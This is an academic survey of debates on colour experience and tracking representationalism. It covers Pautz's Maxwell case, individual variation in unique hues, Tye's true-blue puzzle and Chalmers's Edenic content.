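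The case also doesn't require the intuition about duplicates that Dretske and Tye reject in the cases of Swampman and Twin Harold, because Twin Maxwell isn't anyone's duplicate. His species has a normal evolutionary history, and nobody doubts that he has colour experiences.

However, in presenting the Maxwell case, Pautz weakens the appeal to internal dependence by granting for the sake of argument that reflectances have the structure of unitary and binary hues. A tracking theorist can then say that mixed brain states go with mixed experiences only because they track mixed colours. If so, we have no reason to expect the correlation to hold in a world where an unmixed state tracks a mixed colour. The colour evidence therefore can't establish premise 1 without further reasons to think that the brain state helps determine the experience independently of what it tracks.

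Pautz's second argument for premise 1 relies on the principle that people with the same colour experiences have the same colour-related dispositions to behave, and people with suitably different colour experiences have different ones. He calls this the experience-behaviour link. Paralysed people still have the dispositions, so they are not counterexamples. Nor are people who act differently because their beliefs or desires differ, since their dispositions would match if the rest of their minds did. Pautz is also willing to restrict the principle to worlds like ours. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell sort colours differently, so their colour experiences differ.

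Pautz finds it inconceivable that two normal people could have the same colour experiences but totally different dispositions. But the two men's dispositions differ only slightly, as they must, because a large difference might affect survival and so break the symmetry between them. This makes the principle less compelling here than in the cases that motivate it. Still, denying premise 1 has the odd result that everyone in Twin Maxwell's species, in good light and with healthy eyes, would see a square as half yellowish and sincerely deny that there was any yellow in it. That seems a good reason to accept premise 1, though Pautz acknowledges that it is relatively a priori, not experimental.

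### What the tracking relations imply

Dretske determines what a state has the function of indicating by looking at what is in front of the creature when its senses are working as they evolved to, in the circumstances they evolved for. Under those conditions, Maxwell in his binary state and Twin Maxwell in his unitary state are both looking at a surface with the square's type of reflectance. So both states have the function of indicating that reflectance, which on the tracking view is a shade of orange, and both men see orange.

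Tye's definition gives the same result, because the square's reflectance causes both states in optimal conditions. Neither man is wearing inverting lenses or seeing the square under unusual light, and natural selection produced both visual systems. On Fodor's definition, if we again set aside the retina, each state depends on the same reflectance. Millikan's definition doesn't distinguish the men either, because the systems that use their states need the same thing, whether that is a certain reflectance or ripe fruit.

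Pautz compares Maxwell and Twin Maxwell to a mercury thermometer and a thermoelectric one, which represent the same temperature by different mechanisms. Externalism alone doesn't imply that the two men's experiences are the same, since it is only the claim that duplicates can differ. Their experiences must be the same if awareness is defined by relations to the outside world that both men share.

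Tye's theory can account for some differences in wiring. Pautz adapts an example from Colin McGinn in which Percy and Twin Percy both look at a square. Percy treats it as a square, but Twin Percy behaves in a way that suits circles, and he sorts squares and circles together. Since this behaviour would harm him, Tye can say that conditions aren't optimal for Twin Percy and that his state therefore doesn't track squareness. Tye can't say the same of Twin Maxwell, who finds fruit among leaves as easily as Maxwell does.

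### Whether one of them is wrong

A tracking theorist might still insist that conditions are optimal only for Maxwell, perhaps because his way of sorting colours better fits the real similarities among reflectances. Pautz asks us to imagine having a full physical description of both worlds without knowing which is ours. We could not tell from the description which man's conditions were defective. And if only one of many equally useful ways of sorting colours were optimal, it would be an extraordinary fluke that we had evolved that one.

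Tye also can't say that Twin Maxwell's conditions are bad because Twin Maxwell sees an orange square as pure red, since Tye can't define optimal conditions in terms of correct experience. He seems committed to saying that Twin Maxwell sees the square's colour correctly and has a true belief about it.

### Whether they track different properties after all

Another reply is that each part of a channel state represents something, as the parts of a sentence do. Maxwell's state combines moderate red-green activity with moderate yellow-blue activity, while Twin Maxwell's combines strong red-green activity with no yellow-blue activity, so the two states might represent different things. But on the tracking view, what a part represents depends on what causes it in that species. Pautz stipulates that in both men, being 50 per cent reddish causes the red-green part and being 50 per cent yellowish causes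 the yellow-blue part. The two states therefore represent the same thing, just as different heights of mercury can stand for the same temperature on thermometers with different scales.

*Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)*, a blog post about the 2006 paper, argues that the case refutes at most those theories that assign content only by causal or informational relations, not those that also appeal to behaviour. It reports that Lycan made a similar objection, and that Pautz replied that theories based on behaviour can't assign contents as fine-grained as those of experience. In a comment on the post, Eric Thomson suggested Dretske could say that later neurons extract different information from the same cone signals.

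Thomson's suggestion may apply to many real differences in wiring, because these could change which surfaces produce the same state. But it doesn't apply to Maxwell and Twin Maxwell as Pautz describes them. With the invented wiring above, we could work out either man's channel activity from the other's, so their channels carry the same information about surfaces.

The objection about behaviour is stronger. Pautz considers relations that include behaviour, such as being in a state that leads to successful action when and only when an orange thing is present. Both men bear that relation to the same reflectance. But a theory on which content depends on a person's exact sorting dispositions could assign their experiences different contents. It would no longer be a tracking theory, because those dispositions depend on what is inside the person. Pautz accepts that ruling out such theories takes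 a separate argument. The Maxwell case is therefore evidence against tracking theories but doesn't rule out every physical account of awareness.

### Whether the difference is smaller than it seems

Shoemaker would say that both men experience the square as orange but that the colour appears to them under different qualitative characters. One of his reasons is that if two people with inverted spectra saw different colours, at least one of them would be systematically mistaken. Pautz answers that primitivists about colour can say that both people are right or that both are wrong. He adds that ordinary people would say the square looks orange to one man and red to the other. He also argues from transparency that when we attend to an experience, we find a colour but no further character under which it appears. This last argument is less secure because he has doubts about transparency in hallucination.

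The difference might also shrink if unitary hues aren't special, as some vision scientists now think. The hypothetical wiring in effect rotates the hue circle by an eighth of a turn and preserves the similarities between colours. If nothing distinguishes pure red from its neighbours, the two men have less reason to sort colours differently, and the link between experience and behaviour gives less support to premise 1.

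Pautz therefore offers other cases with the same structure. Suppose that two people, again in different possible worlds, have the same disturbance in a leg. Their wiring evolved differently, so neurons in the areas relevant to pain intensity fire much faster in one of them, who also groans more and tries harder to relieve the pain. If both states have the function of indicating the same disturbance, the tracking view implies that the two people are in equal pain. This is harder to accept than the claim that Maxwell and Twin Maxwell see the same colour, and the pain case doesn't depend on opponent channels or pure hues. The tracking theorist could say that one person overreacts, but would have to explain why, since both systems are assumed to work as they evolved to.

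### Letting the brain choose the shade

A reductionist could instead accept that the experiences differ and build the brain's contribution into the awareness relation. What someone is aware of would then depend both on what causes her state and on the state's internal properties, such as the behaviour it tends to cause. Pautz objected that this was only the outline of a theory, because nobody had given a rule for combining the two factors like the one for adding two forces. He thought the rule would have to be fairly simple, or it would be hard to see how our word "aware" could refer to the relation.

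In 2022, Dalbey and Saad proposed such a rule. According to their structure-matching theory, someone has an experience of a property F if and only if she is in a brain state that plays the right functional role for experience and meets two conditions:

1. The state tracks a broad property of which F is a specific form, as orange is a specific form of being coloured.
2. F is the specific form whose structure most closely matches the state's internal structure.

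Suppose Maxwell's and Twin Maxwell's states both track the property of being coloured. Maxwell's state has a binary structure and so matches orange, while Twin Maxwell's has a unitary structure and so matches red. Dalbey and Saad can therefore hold that the two have different experiences while keeping tracking in their theory. The theory also covers shades that nobody has encountered, since a state's structure can select a shade that no surface has ever had.

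Their structure-matching theory also avoids most of an objection that Pautz raised against two-factor theories. In it, Bob and Nob have the same brain states beyond the receptors and the same dispositions, but their receptors evolved so that different surfaces cause those states. If the external factor makes their experiences differ, they are a counterexample to the experience-behaviour link. On the structure-matching theory, they can have the same experience as long as their states track the same broad property, because the same structure then selects the same shade.

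The theory is only as definite as its notion of structure. Dalbey and Saad suggest that the structure of a shade might be its position in the space of similarities among colours, and the structure of a brain state its position in a corresponding space of brain states. But if the space of hues were perfectly symmetrical, a state's position would not determine whether it matched orange or red. They reply that it isn't obvious that any actual space of sensible properties is symmetrical, and that they could also appeal to other kinds of structure, such as the difference between unitary and binary hues. They would need to do so in the invented version of the Maxwell case, because similarities alone don't distinguish the two men's states.

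Dalbey and Saad state the theory as a claim about which non-mental facts determine experience by natural law, and they allow that a dualist could accept it. Making it a reduction would require identifying awareness with the combination of tracking and matching. The colours would also have to be physical and have the right structure, so the reductionist still needs something like hue-magnitudes.

Twin Maxwell would then be aware of the reflectance type identified with pure red while looking at a square that has a different one, so he would be mistaken even though nothing was wrong with his eyes or the light. Dalbey and Saad expect such errors about specific shades to be widespread and regard this as a strength of their theory. But if Maxwell is right and Twin Maxwell is wrong, our own success seems to be luck. Combining the theory with primitive colours would remove the need to find this structure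 in reflectances, but then only awareness would be physical.

### Colours as powers to affect perceivers

According to Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, one half of the tracking view is the claim that sensible properties are independent of our responses. Uriah Kriegel and Jesse Prinz instead follow Shoemaker in taking these properties to be response-dependent, but they keep a tracking theory of how we represent them.

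On this kind of view, Maxwell's experience represents the square's power to cause the binary state in perceivers like Maxwell, and Twin Maxwell's represents its power to cause the unitary state in perceivers like Twin Maxwell. A surface with the square's reflectance has both powers, just as chocolate can be poisonous to dogs and harmless to humans. So the two experiences differ and neither man is wrong. If the states are brain states, the powers are physical. Defining redness this way also avoids the circularity that worried Lycan, because the definition doesn't refer to experiences of red.

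Pautz has argued that these powers don't combine well with a tracking theory like Dretske's. One difficulty is explaining why Maxwell's state tracks the power and not the reflectance. The reflectance causes the state, and it is hard to see how the power to cause the state could also cause it. It is also unclear whether Maxwell's ancestors gained anything more from a state that indicated the fruit's power to cause it than from one that indicated the fruit's reflectance. If the state tracks the reflectance, the two men are again aware of the same property.

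Almost any state that something regularly causes is a sign of that thing's power to cause it. A thermometer reading of 20 degrees indicates a power to produce that reading, though we would ordinarily say it represents the temperature. So if Kriegel and Prinz say that the state tracks both properties but experience presents only the power, they need a reason why experience is different from the thermometer reading. The reason can't just be that this gives the right result for Maxwell and Twin Maxwell.

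Jonathan Schaffer suggested to Pautz that each sensible property might be an ordered pair, consisting of an internal property of the perceiver's state and the external property it tracks. This gives a simple rule for what a person is aware of, namely the pair formed by her own internal state and its normal cause. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell track the same external property but have different internal ones, so they are aware of different pairs. Pautz rejects the proposal partly because it conflicts with transparency. The orange that Maxwell sees seems to be spread over the square, and it is hard to believe that this orange is a pair whose first member is a feature of his brain.

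A response-dependent view would therefore keep the reduction if its defenders could specify a physical relation that connects Maxwell's state with the square's power to affect him and not with its reflectance. The relations that Dretske and Tye propose seem to connect his state with the reflectance.

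## Differences in colour experience between people and between species

Maxwell and Twin Maxwell are merely possible, but actual people with normal colour vision also see the same things differently. Colour scientists measure this by asking people to pick out the unitary hues, which are known in colour science as unique hues. An observer might adjust the wavelength of a light until it looks green with no blue or yellow in it. *Individual Differences in Color Vision* (Webster 2015) reports that the wavelengths people choose for pure green run from about 490 to 560 nanometres, nearly a quarter of the visible spectrum. For pure blue they run from about 465 to 495, and for pure yellow from about 570 to 590. No single wavelength looks pure red, but people also disagree about red when researchers use printed samples or computer displays.

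*Locating the Unique Hues* describes a study by Schefrin and Werner in which a light that looked pure green to some people looked pure blue to others. The lowest wavelength chosen as pure green was 21 nanometres below the average, and the highest was 27 above it.

Some differences between people arise before light reaches the cones. The lens contains a pigment that absorbs short wavelengths and gets denser with age. The macular pigment, which covers the centre of the retina, also absorbs short wavelengths. At the wavelength it absorbs best, it lets through about a third of the light on average, but the amount can differ tenfold between people. The cones also vary, and a common difference in the gene for the long-wavelength cone pigment shifts that cone's peak sensitivity by 4 to 7 nanometres. Because the genes for the long- and medium-wavelength pigments are on the X chromosome, a woman can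 inherit two versions of one of these genes and have four types of cone. Webster says it has been hard to establish from behaviour that any woman's colour vision has a fourth dimension.

These facts explain why lights that match for one person don't match for another. They explain much less of the variation in how the lights look, and Webster calls the causes of that variation "enigmatic". *Unique Hues* reports Kuehni's observation that a person's unique hues don't all shift together, and expresses doubt that physiology can account for all the variation. Webster and his colleagues have suggested that people's "visual diets", the colours they are used to seeing, are partly responsible.

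Other animals differ from us in the number or type of their colour receptors. Most mammals have two types of cone. Honeybees have three types of colour receptor, as we do, but one of theirs responds best to ultraviolet. Pigeons have at least four types of cone, and some mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor. In many species of New World monkey, males have two types of cone while some females have three.

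### The puzzle of true blue

In 2006 Tye turned the human findings into a puzzle. John and Jane both pass the standard tests of colour vision and look at the same coloured chip in good light. The chip looks pure blue ("true blue") to John but slightly greenish blue to Jane. Nothing can be both pure blue and greenish blue all over at the same time, so it seems that at most one of them is right. But no fact about John, Jane or the light seems to favour either. Cutter lists the options in *Unknowable Color Facts*: both are right, neither is, or only one is.

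The puzzle is harder for a tracking theorist than for someone who merely believes that objects are coloured. On Tye's 2000 definition, an experience represents whatever would cause it in optimal conditions. If conditions are optimal for both John and Jane, then each experience represents a property that the chip has, so both are correct. The experiences differ in character, so they must represent different properties, and the chip has both. A tracking theorist must say either that conditions aren't optimal for one of them or that the chip can be both pure blue and greenish blue.

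### Block's argument from sex, race and age

Block had already used such variation against representationalism itself. In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, Block (1999) suggested that people of different sexes, races or ages have colour spectra slightly shifted relative to one another. Such a shift is less dramatic than one person seeing red where another sees green, but he thought it could support some of the same conclusions.

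Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work quotes his main evidence. Someone looking into an anomaloscope adjusts a mixture of red and green light until it matches an orange light beside it. Women tend to find men's matches too green or too red. Block adds that macular pigment varies with age and with the pigmentation of the skin. Applied to a coloured chip, his argument runs as follows:

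1. The chip looks slightly different to Jack and to Jill.
2. Both see it correctly, because we have no reason to regard the colour vision of either sex, or of any race or age group, as abnormal.
3. If both see it correctly, their experiences represent it as having the same colour.
4. So two experiences can have the same representational content but different phenomenal character.

Block chose these groups to discourage the reply that one is normal and the other defective. He thinks Jack and Jill represent the chip as having the same colour but perceive that colour in different ways, and that these ways of perceiving are a matter of their own brain states.

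The third step is open to question, because two experiences can both be correct without having the same content. In the anomaloscope, the mixture and the orange light differ physically even when Jack can't tell them apart. When Jill sees one half as redder, she is responding to a real difference that he misses, and he may in turn reject a match that she accepts. A tracking theorist can say that they classify lights differently but that both are accurate.

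The second step is also doubtful. Someone with healthy eyes can still be wrong about a slight tinge of green. And someone can think that either Jack or Jill is mistaken about the chip without thinking that one sex is generally worse at seeing colours.

### Whether one of them is right

Byrne and Hilbert (2007), in *Truest blue*, accept that either John or Jane misperceives the chip. If it is pure blue, Jane is wrong about it. Such cases are common, so people often misperceive fine shades, but Byrne and Hilbert don't find this paradoxical.

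Cutter defends this position against the charge that it makes error too widespread. Jane is still right that the chip is blue and nearly right about its shade. We also make small, systematic errors about space, since objects appear to be arranged in ways that slightly violate Euclidean geometry. The view doesn't arbitrarily favour John either, because defenders such as Tye don't claim to know who is right.

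Hardin objected that if there is a fact about which things are pure green, there ought to be some way to find out what it is. Cutter replies that we shouldn't assume that every fact is knowable. He also argues that every major theory on which objects are coloured, including those on which John and Jane are both right, implies that some facts about colour are unknowable.

A tracking theorist can't appeal to ignorance so easily. We can measure the chip's reflectance, but we don't know which type of reflectance is pure blue. On the tracking view, this depends on which type the relevant brain states track. Cutter grants that we could work out who is right from a complete theory of representation, though he thinks such a theory may need a major breakthrough. Dretske and Tye, however, define representation, and their definitions, together with the facts about John, Jane and their ancestors, should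 imply that one experience is correct and the other isn't.

In *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"*, Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007) put a similar question to Byrne and Hilbert, asking what makes one experience of the chip correct at the expense of the other. Byrne and Hilbert answer that the two experiences represent the chip in incompatible ways, and that the chip is at most one of those ways. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin reply that this only restates the question.

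Tye considered answering that John's or Jane's visual system isn't working as it evolved to. But he doubted this, because our ancestors saw things against many backgrounds and in many kinds of light, and a thing doesn't look exactly the same shade in all of them. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin, in *True Colors*, find it deeply implausible that someone's visual system malfunctions whenever two normal people see a surface differently. Since people's choices for pure green cover so much of the spectrum, Tye's suggestion would imply that most of us have defective colour vision.

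### Coarse and fine colours

Tye preferred to distinguish coarse colours, such as blue, from fine ones, such as pure blue and greenish blue. He proposed that detecting blue helped our ancestors but detecting pure blue didn't, so evolution made us reliable only about coarse colours. On his view, John and Jane both see correctly that the chip is blue. They also represent its fine shade, but only one of them gets it right, and does so by chance.

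Cohen and colleagues replied that people disagree about coarse colours too. They cited a 2005 study by Malkoc and colleagues in which people named 34 samples using eight colour categories. Seven samples were each called blue by at least one person, but 80 per cent of the participants agreed on only two of these, and none of the seven was called blue by everyone.

Tye answered that such people needn't be misperceiving anything. Suppose that a surface is orange, which for Tye means reddish and yellowish, and that it looks orange to John but red to Jane. Jane correctly sees that it is reddish but fails to see that it is yellowish. In their 2007 reply, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that someone who misses the yellowishness isn't reliably detecting yellowishness or orange. With another surface, John might miss it instead. Since people vary in this way about every coarse colour, normal people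 would not be reliable about any of them. This conclusion may be too strong, because a detector can miss borderline cases and still be reliable overall, although many cases are borderline if people agree on only two of seven bluish samples.

A footnote in *True Colors* raises a more serious problem for the tracking view. If evolution didn't design us to detect fine shades, then our visual systems never detect them as designed. So a theory that defines content by what the visual system detects when it works as designed doesn't assign any fine shade to John's experience. Dretske's view has the same problem, since it says a state represents pure blue only if the state has the function of indicating pure blue.

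If a tracking theorist responds that experience represents only coarse colours, then John's and Jane's experiences have the same content, blue, but differ in character, as Block concluded. Dalbey and Saad's structure-matching theory does better, because the internal structure of each person's brain state determines the shade. But tracking then explains only why John and Jane both see some colour, not why they see different shades.

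*Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* argues that people who believe in objective colours should conclude that pure hues don't exist. We then wouldn't have to ask which things are pure blue, but John would still have an experience of pure blue, with nothing for it to track. The proposal also fits badly with the theory of hue-magnitudes, because if a surface can be bluish without being reddish or greenish, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be pure blue.

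### Many colours at once

The tracking theorist could instead deny that pure blue excludes greenish blue. A surface belongs to many overlapping types of reflectance, and John's and Jane's visual systems might track different ones. On this view, often called colour pluralism, the chip has both colours, whether or not anyone is looking at it. Davies (2014) notes that reflectance types are in one sense relative to interests, but that this doesn't make them relations to perceivers or powers to affect them. Similarly, a gardener's interests explain why we group certain plants as weeds, but the plants would have the same leaves and roots without those interests.

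Pluralism works well for differences between species, where it is hard to believe that only one species sees the true colours. Suppose two petals reflect the same light between 400 and 700 nanometres but only one reflects ultraviolet. They may match for us but not for a bee, because the bee's visual system tracks a difference that ours does not. The tracking view then implies that the bee's experiences differ from ours and that neither of us is mistaken. *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited* describes similar disagreements between people and pigeons over which surfaces match, and infers that at least one surface in such a pair must look different to the pigeon than it does to us.

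This treatment might also extend to differences within a species, such as those among New World monkeys. A female with three types of cone can distinguish some surfaces that look the same to her brother, who has only two, though there is nothing wrong with his eyes. John and Jane might differ in a similar but less dramatic way.

Byrne and Hilbert's simplified formulas for hue-magnitudes show how this could work, though they don't draw this conclusion. In these formulas, L, M and S are cone responses, which differ between people because their cones differ in sensitivity. Suppose that for John the chip gives L = 8, M = 8 and S = 20. Since L − M is 0, the chip is neither reddish nor greenish. Its bluishness is 20 − 16 = 4, so it is pure blue. If Jane's long-wavelength cones respond slightly less to this light, L might be 7.5 for her. The chip's greenishness is then 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 and its bluishness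 is 20 − 15.5 = 4.5, so it is 10 per cent greenish and 90 per cent bluish.

The chip has both sets of proportions, one defined by John's cones and the other by Jane's, so John and Jane can both be right. The example also suggests why pure blue and greenish blue seem incompatible. A single visual system can't respond to the chip in both ways at once, so nobody sees a surface as having both colours.

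However, this solution makes it harder for two people to have the same colour experience. One person might see pure green at 500 nanometres and another at 550. If each looked at the light that was pure green to them, both would say it looked green with no blue or yellow in it. But if their states track different properties, then on the tracking view they are seeing different colours, even if their brains are responding in the same way.

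Pluralism also fits some definitions of tracking better than others. Tye's 2000 definition is about what would cause a state in a particular creature, so it easily allows John's and Jane's experiences to have different contents. Dretske's definition depends on what such states indicated in the creature's ancestors. John and Jane share many distant ancestors, who presumably varied as much as people do now, so it is unclear how John's and Jane's states could have acquired different functions.

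### Colours relative to perceivers

Jonathan Cohen, one of Tye's critics, holds that John and Jane are both right because colours are relative to perceivers and circumstances. On this view, called relationalism, the chip is pure blue for John in his circumstances and greenish blue for Jane in hers. These colours are compatible, just as a chair can be to John's left and to Jane's right. Relationalists deny that anything is pure blue except in relation to someone, so they disagree with pluralists, who say that the chip is both pure blue and greenish blue without qualification.

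Relationalism explains why we can't find a fact that favours John or Jane. But when John calls the chip pure blue and Jane says it isn't, they seem to disagree, whereas on Cohen's view each may be saying something true about the chip in relation to themselves. Tye objected that many versions of the view are circular because they define blue in terms of looking blue. Cohen and colleagues answered that he had ignored published replies to this objection.

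Relationalism accounts for differences between species as easily as those between people, since it allows a petal to have one colour for a bee and another for us. But relational colours are harder to fit into a tracking theory than pluralist colours. A tracking theorist who accepted relationalism would have to explain why John's brain state tracks the chip's relation to him and not simply its reflectance. Response-dependent views faced the same problem in the case of Maxwell.

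### Whether anyone is right

Hardin concludes that physical objects have no colours, so John and Jane are both wrong. Byrne and Hilbert say this may be the most popular view among colour scientists. Cutter explains how someone might reach it. If the chip had a specific shade, some normal person would presumably see that shade correctly. So if nobody does, the chip probably has no shade and therefore no colour, and the same is presumably true of other objects. Tracking theorists can't accept this conclusion, because they need colours to have instances.

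The case presents no special difficulty for Pautz. On his view, John and Jane are aware of different primitive colours because their brains respond differently to the chip, and the chip has neither colour. He argues that if the brain "made up" the properties we experience, it would be an inexplicable coincidence for objects to have had them before there were any perceivers.

In *Pautz on the laws of appearance, internalism, and color realism*, Speaks (2022) asks why learning that experience depends on the brain should make us stop believing that bananas are yellow. If we discovered that our mathematical thoughts depended only on internal facts, we wouldn't stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Pautz could answer that colour is different because we have independent evidence that our colour experiences match the properties of objects poorly. But Speaks points out that this evidence would be the main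 reason for denying that objects are coloured, whether or not internalism is true.

The case of John and Jane gives Pautz some support. If the chip has a single primitive colour, at least one of them is aware of the wrong colour, so a healthy brain doesn't guarantee that the colour someone is aware of is the colour the object has. But the case doesn't show that both of them are wrong.

### Why actual variation may not be decisive

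In his 2014 reply to Hilbert and Klein, Pautz denies that Block's appeal to actual variation easily refutes phenomenal externalism. The case of John and Jane suggests why it may not. A counterexample to the tracking view needs two people who track the same property but have different experiences, and John and Jane may track different properties because their lenses, macular pigments or cones differ. If they do track the same one, a tracking theorist could still say that one of them has a slightly defective visual system, though this is less plausible when so many people disagree. The Maxwell case rules out both replies by stipulation.

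Actual variation would matter more if scientists traced it to processing beyond the cones, where Webster says much less is known about individual differences. He reports that the ratio of long- to medium-wavelength cones ranges from about 1:1 to 16.5:1 in people with normal colour vision. Yet the wavelengths they choose for pure yellow differ by only about 20 nanometres, so later processing may compensate for much of the difference in the cones. If two people had the same lenses, pigments and cones but still disagreed about which chip was pure blue, they would be much closer to Maxwell and Twin Maxwell. A tracking theorist could not explain their disagreement by differences in what reaches the brain from the eye.

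## Chalmers's Edenic content and the two-stage view

Pautz thinks that John and Jane are both wrong about the colour of the chip, and colour pluralists think they are both right. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, Chalmers argues that there is some truth in both views, because a colour experience has more than one representational content and so can be accurate by one standard and inaccurate by another. On his view, the woman sees the colour of her tomato correctly by our ordinary standard, though nobody has ever seen the colour of anything correctly by a stricter one.

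### Russellian and Fregean content

Chalmers asks which content an experience has purely because of its phenomenal character, so that any experience with the same character must have it too. The two main candidates are called Russellian and Fregean content, after Bertrand Russell and Gottlob Frege.

A Russellian content is built from objects and properties. The character of the woman's experience can't determine a content about this particular tomato, such as that it is red and lies at a certain place, because she could have the same experience with another tomato, or with no tomato during her fever. Its character could more plausibly determine the content that something red is at a certain distance and in a certain direction from her. This content still contains a property, so if character determines it, every experience with the same character must attribute that property.

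A Fregean content consists of conditions that pick out objects and properties. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, but the first picks it out as a bright object in the evening sky and the second as a bright object in the morning sky. Similarly, an experience of red might pick out a property as the one that normally causes experiences of this kind in the perceiver. A certain type of reflectance meets that condition for us, and a different type might meet it for somebody else.

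Chalmers uses an inverted spectrum to argue against a physical Russellian account of an experience's character. Suppose that in another community, ripe tomatoes normally look the way leaves look to us, and leaves look the way ripe tomatoes do. In strange light, a man from that community looks at a ripe tomato and has exactly the experience that a woman from ours has when she looks at hers in normal light. Her experience is accurate and his is not, yet the two tomatoes may have all the same intrinsic properties. If both experiences attributed the same intrinsic property, both would be accurate or both inaccurate. So they must attribute different properties, although they have the same character. Making the property relational doesn't help, because the man and the woman could be looking at the same tomato, which can't both have a property and lack it.

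On the tracking view, this case is impossible, because the man's state tracks the reflectance of leaves and he therefore sees green. But Pautz argues from the Maxwell case that the brain's wiring helps determine which colour a person sees. If he is right, it seems the same experience could accompany different reflectances.

Fregean content fits the case better, since both experiences can contain the same condition even if different properties meet it. It is also consistent with the intuition that the tomato could have been just as it looks even if nobody had ever existed. Although the condition is defined in terms of a perceiver, the reflectance that meets it doesn't depend on one. This was roughly Chalmers's view in 2004.

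Chalmers later came to think that Fregean content leaves something out. When the woman looks at a tomato and the man looks at a leaf, they have the same experience, and in a strong sense the two things look the same colour. But on the Fregean view, their experiences attribute different properties and share only a way of picking those properties out. Fregean content also seems too complicated, because the woman finds redness on the tomato, and nothing in her experience seems to concern causes or other experiences.

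Another problem is that a table top can both look and feel flat, and the two experiences seem to present it as the same flatness. But the normal cause of the visual experience might have turned out to differ from the normal cause of the tactile one. Chalmers doesn't think any of these points refutes the Fregean view, because the character of an experience could determine a content without resembling it. But we would then need to explain how such a simple experience comes to have such a complicated content.

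### The story of Eden

Chalmers thinks primitivism best describes how things look. A tomato's redness seems to be a simple quality spread over its surface. To explain what it would take for things to be exactly as they look, he tells a story about the Garden of Eden, where apples were "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red" and people were directly acquainted with this redness. Then they ate from the Tree of Illusion and found that a thing could look different without changing. They also ate from the Tree of Science and learned that light and nerve signals connect apples with experiences of apples, and that they could explain these experiences without primitive redness.

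The Edenic content of an experience is that things have the primitive properties it presents. A world could satisfy that content and still contain illusions, atoms and light waves, as long as the right properties were in the right places. Apples in it could be perfectly red without anyone seeing them. Chalmers is inclined to think such a world is possible, because we seem able to conceive of one and it took empirical discoveries to make us doubt that we lived in one.

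Chalmers gives several reasons for thinking that our world isn't like this. Illusions are weak evidence, since some experiences could be illusory and others accurate. A stronger reason is that primitive colours would add something to the world without helping to explain why we see what we see.

But he relies most on another inversion. Suppose that the same apple normally looks red in one community and green in another, and that everyone's eyes and brains work equally well. If both communities are right, the apple is perfectly red and perfectly green. And since, for any colour, some possible community would see the apple as having it, the apple has every perfect colour, and nobody could be wrong about the colour of anything. If only one community is right, it is hard to say what makes it right. We would also have little reason to think it was ours, because evolution could have produced either.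 Chalmers concludes that the apple has neither perfect colour.

### The tomato by two standards

If experiences had only Edenic content, the woman's experience of a ripe tomato in daylight would be no more accurate than her experience of a white ball under a red lamp. Chalmers avoids this result by distinguishing two kinds of veridicality, or accuracy. An experience is perfectly veridical if its object has the primitive property the experience presents, and imperfectly veridical if its object has a property that *matches* the primitive one. Roughly, a property matches perfect redness for a perceiver if it normally causes that perceiver to have experiences of red, as perfect redness does in Eden. For the woman, that property is a type of reflectance, or whatever gives a surface that type of reflectance.

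This is why Chalmers calls his view a two-stage view. At the first stage, the woman's experience has the Edenic content that something primitively red is in front of her. At the second stage, it has the Fregean content that something in front of her has the property that matches primitive red. In her surroundings, this condition picks out a particular physical property, so her experience also has an ordinary Russellian content that attributes this property to the tomato.

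The results for the woman and the man with the inverted spectrum are as follows:

| Perceiver and object | Primitive colour presented | Perfectly veridical? | What matches that colour for this perceiver | Imperfectly veridical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, tomato in daylight | Red | No | Tomato's type of reflectance | Yes |
| Woman, white ball under red lamp | Red | No | Tomato's type of reflectance | No |
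| Man, tomato in daylight | Green | No | Tomato's type of reflectance | Yes |
| Man, tomato in strange light | Red | No | Leaf's type of reflectance | No |
| Man, leaf in daylight | Red | No | Leaf's type of reflectance | Yes |

When the woman looks at a tomato and the man looks at a leaf, both experiences present primitive red, which explains the sense in which the tomato and the leaf look the same colour. But the experiences attribute different reflectances, and both people are right. John and Jane are also both right. Matching is always relative to a perceiver, so the chip's reflectance can match pure blue for him and greenish blue for her.

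Chalmers thinks the word "red" ordinarily refers to the matching physical property, so it is true that ripe tomatoes are red. Tye largely agrees, but the two disagree about whether that physical property determines what it is like to see red.

### What it takes to match

Normal causation is only a first approximation to matching, because Chalmers faces the same problem that Hardin raised about optimal conditions. A white floor in shadow and a grey floor in sunlight may cause similar experiences, and both conditions are normal. Chalmers prefers to answer that the experiences differ, because the first floor looks both white and in shadow. The Edenic content of that experience is that the floor is perfectly white and that a perfect shadow lies in its surface. A reflectance matches the whiteness. The best match for the shadow is that something blocks the light, although this is a relation to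 other things and the shadow seems to be in the floor itself.

Matching also applies to colours as a group. The space of physical properties matches the space of primitive colours if most of those properties normally cause experiences of the corresponding primitive colours. This allows for exceptions such as Saul Kripke's "killer yellow", a shade that kills anyone who looks at it. Killer yellow never causes an experience, but it has a match because of its place among the other colours.

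Nothing in the look of a tomato seems to correspond to matching. Chalmers thinks matching comes from how we reason from experience. If the woman learned that the ball looked red only because of the lamp, she would decide that the ball wasn't as it seemed. If she learned that the tomato's surface was of the kind that usually looks red to her, she would trust her experience, whatever that kind turned out to be.

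Someone else might respond to the discovery of reflectances by rejecting all their colour experiences. Chalmers isn't sure whether this would be less rational. If it isn't less rational, character alone doesn't determine when an experience is accurate in the ordinary sense, and we have to add a standard. He finds it somewhat more plausible that this standard comes from the person assessing the experience than from the person having it.

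Pain has no clear match. The pain in a sprained ankle seems to be a quality of the ankle itself, but we can't conceive of it existing unfelt. Chalmers doubts that an intrinsic quality of an ankle could guarantee the existence of an experience, so he concludes that perfect pain is impossible, like a round square. Tissue damage is intrinsic to the ankle but can exist unfelt, while the power to cause pain is tied to experience but isn't intrinsic. Neither is much like perfect pain, which may be why people don't call an intense pain illusory when they learn there is no damage. On a tracking view like Tye's, such a pain misrepresents the body.

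### Shape and space

Chalmers applies the same theory to shape. He borrows from Brad Thompson an "El Greco" world, in which everything is ten times longer in one direction than here but otherwise behaves the same. What we would call long, thin rectangles look square to its inhabitants. If we discovered that our own region was stretched like this compared with the rest of the universe, we wouldn't conclude that we had always been wrong about shapes. So an experience of a square can attribute squareness in one world and a kind of rectangularity in another, although it presents perfect squareness in both. In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, Chalmers also asks whether everything could always have been mirror-reversed or twice as big as it seems.

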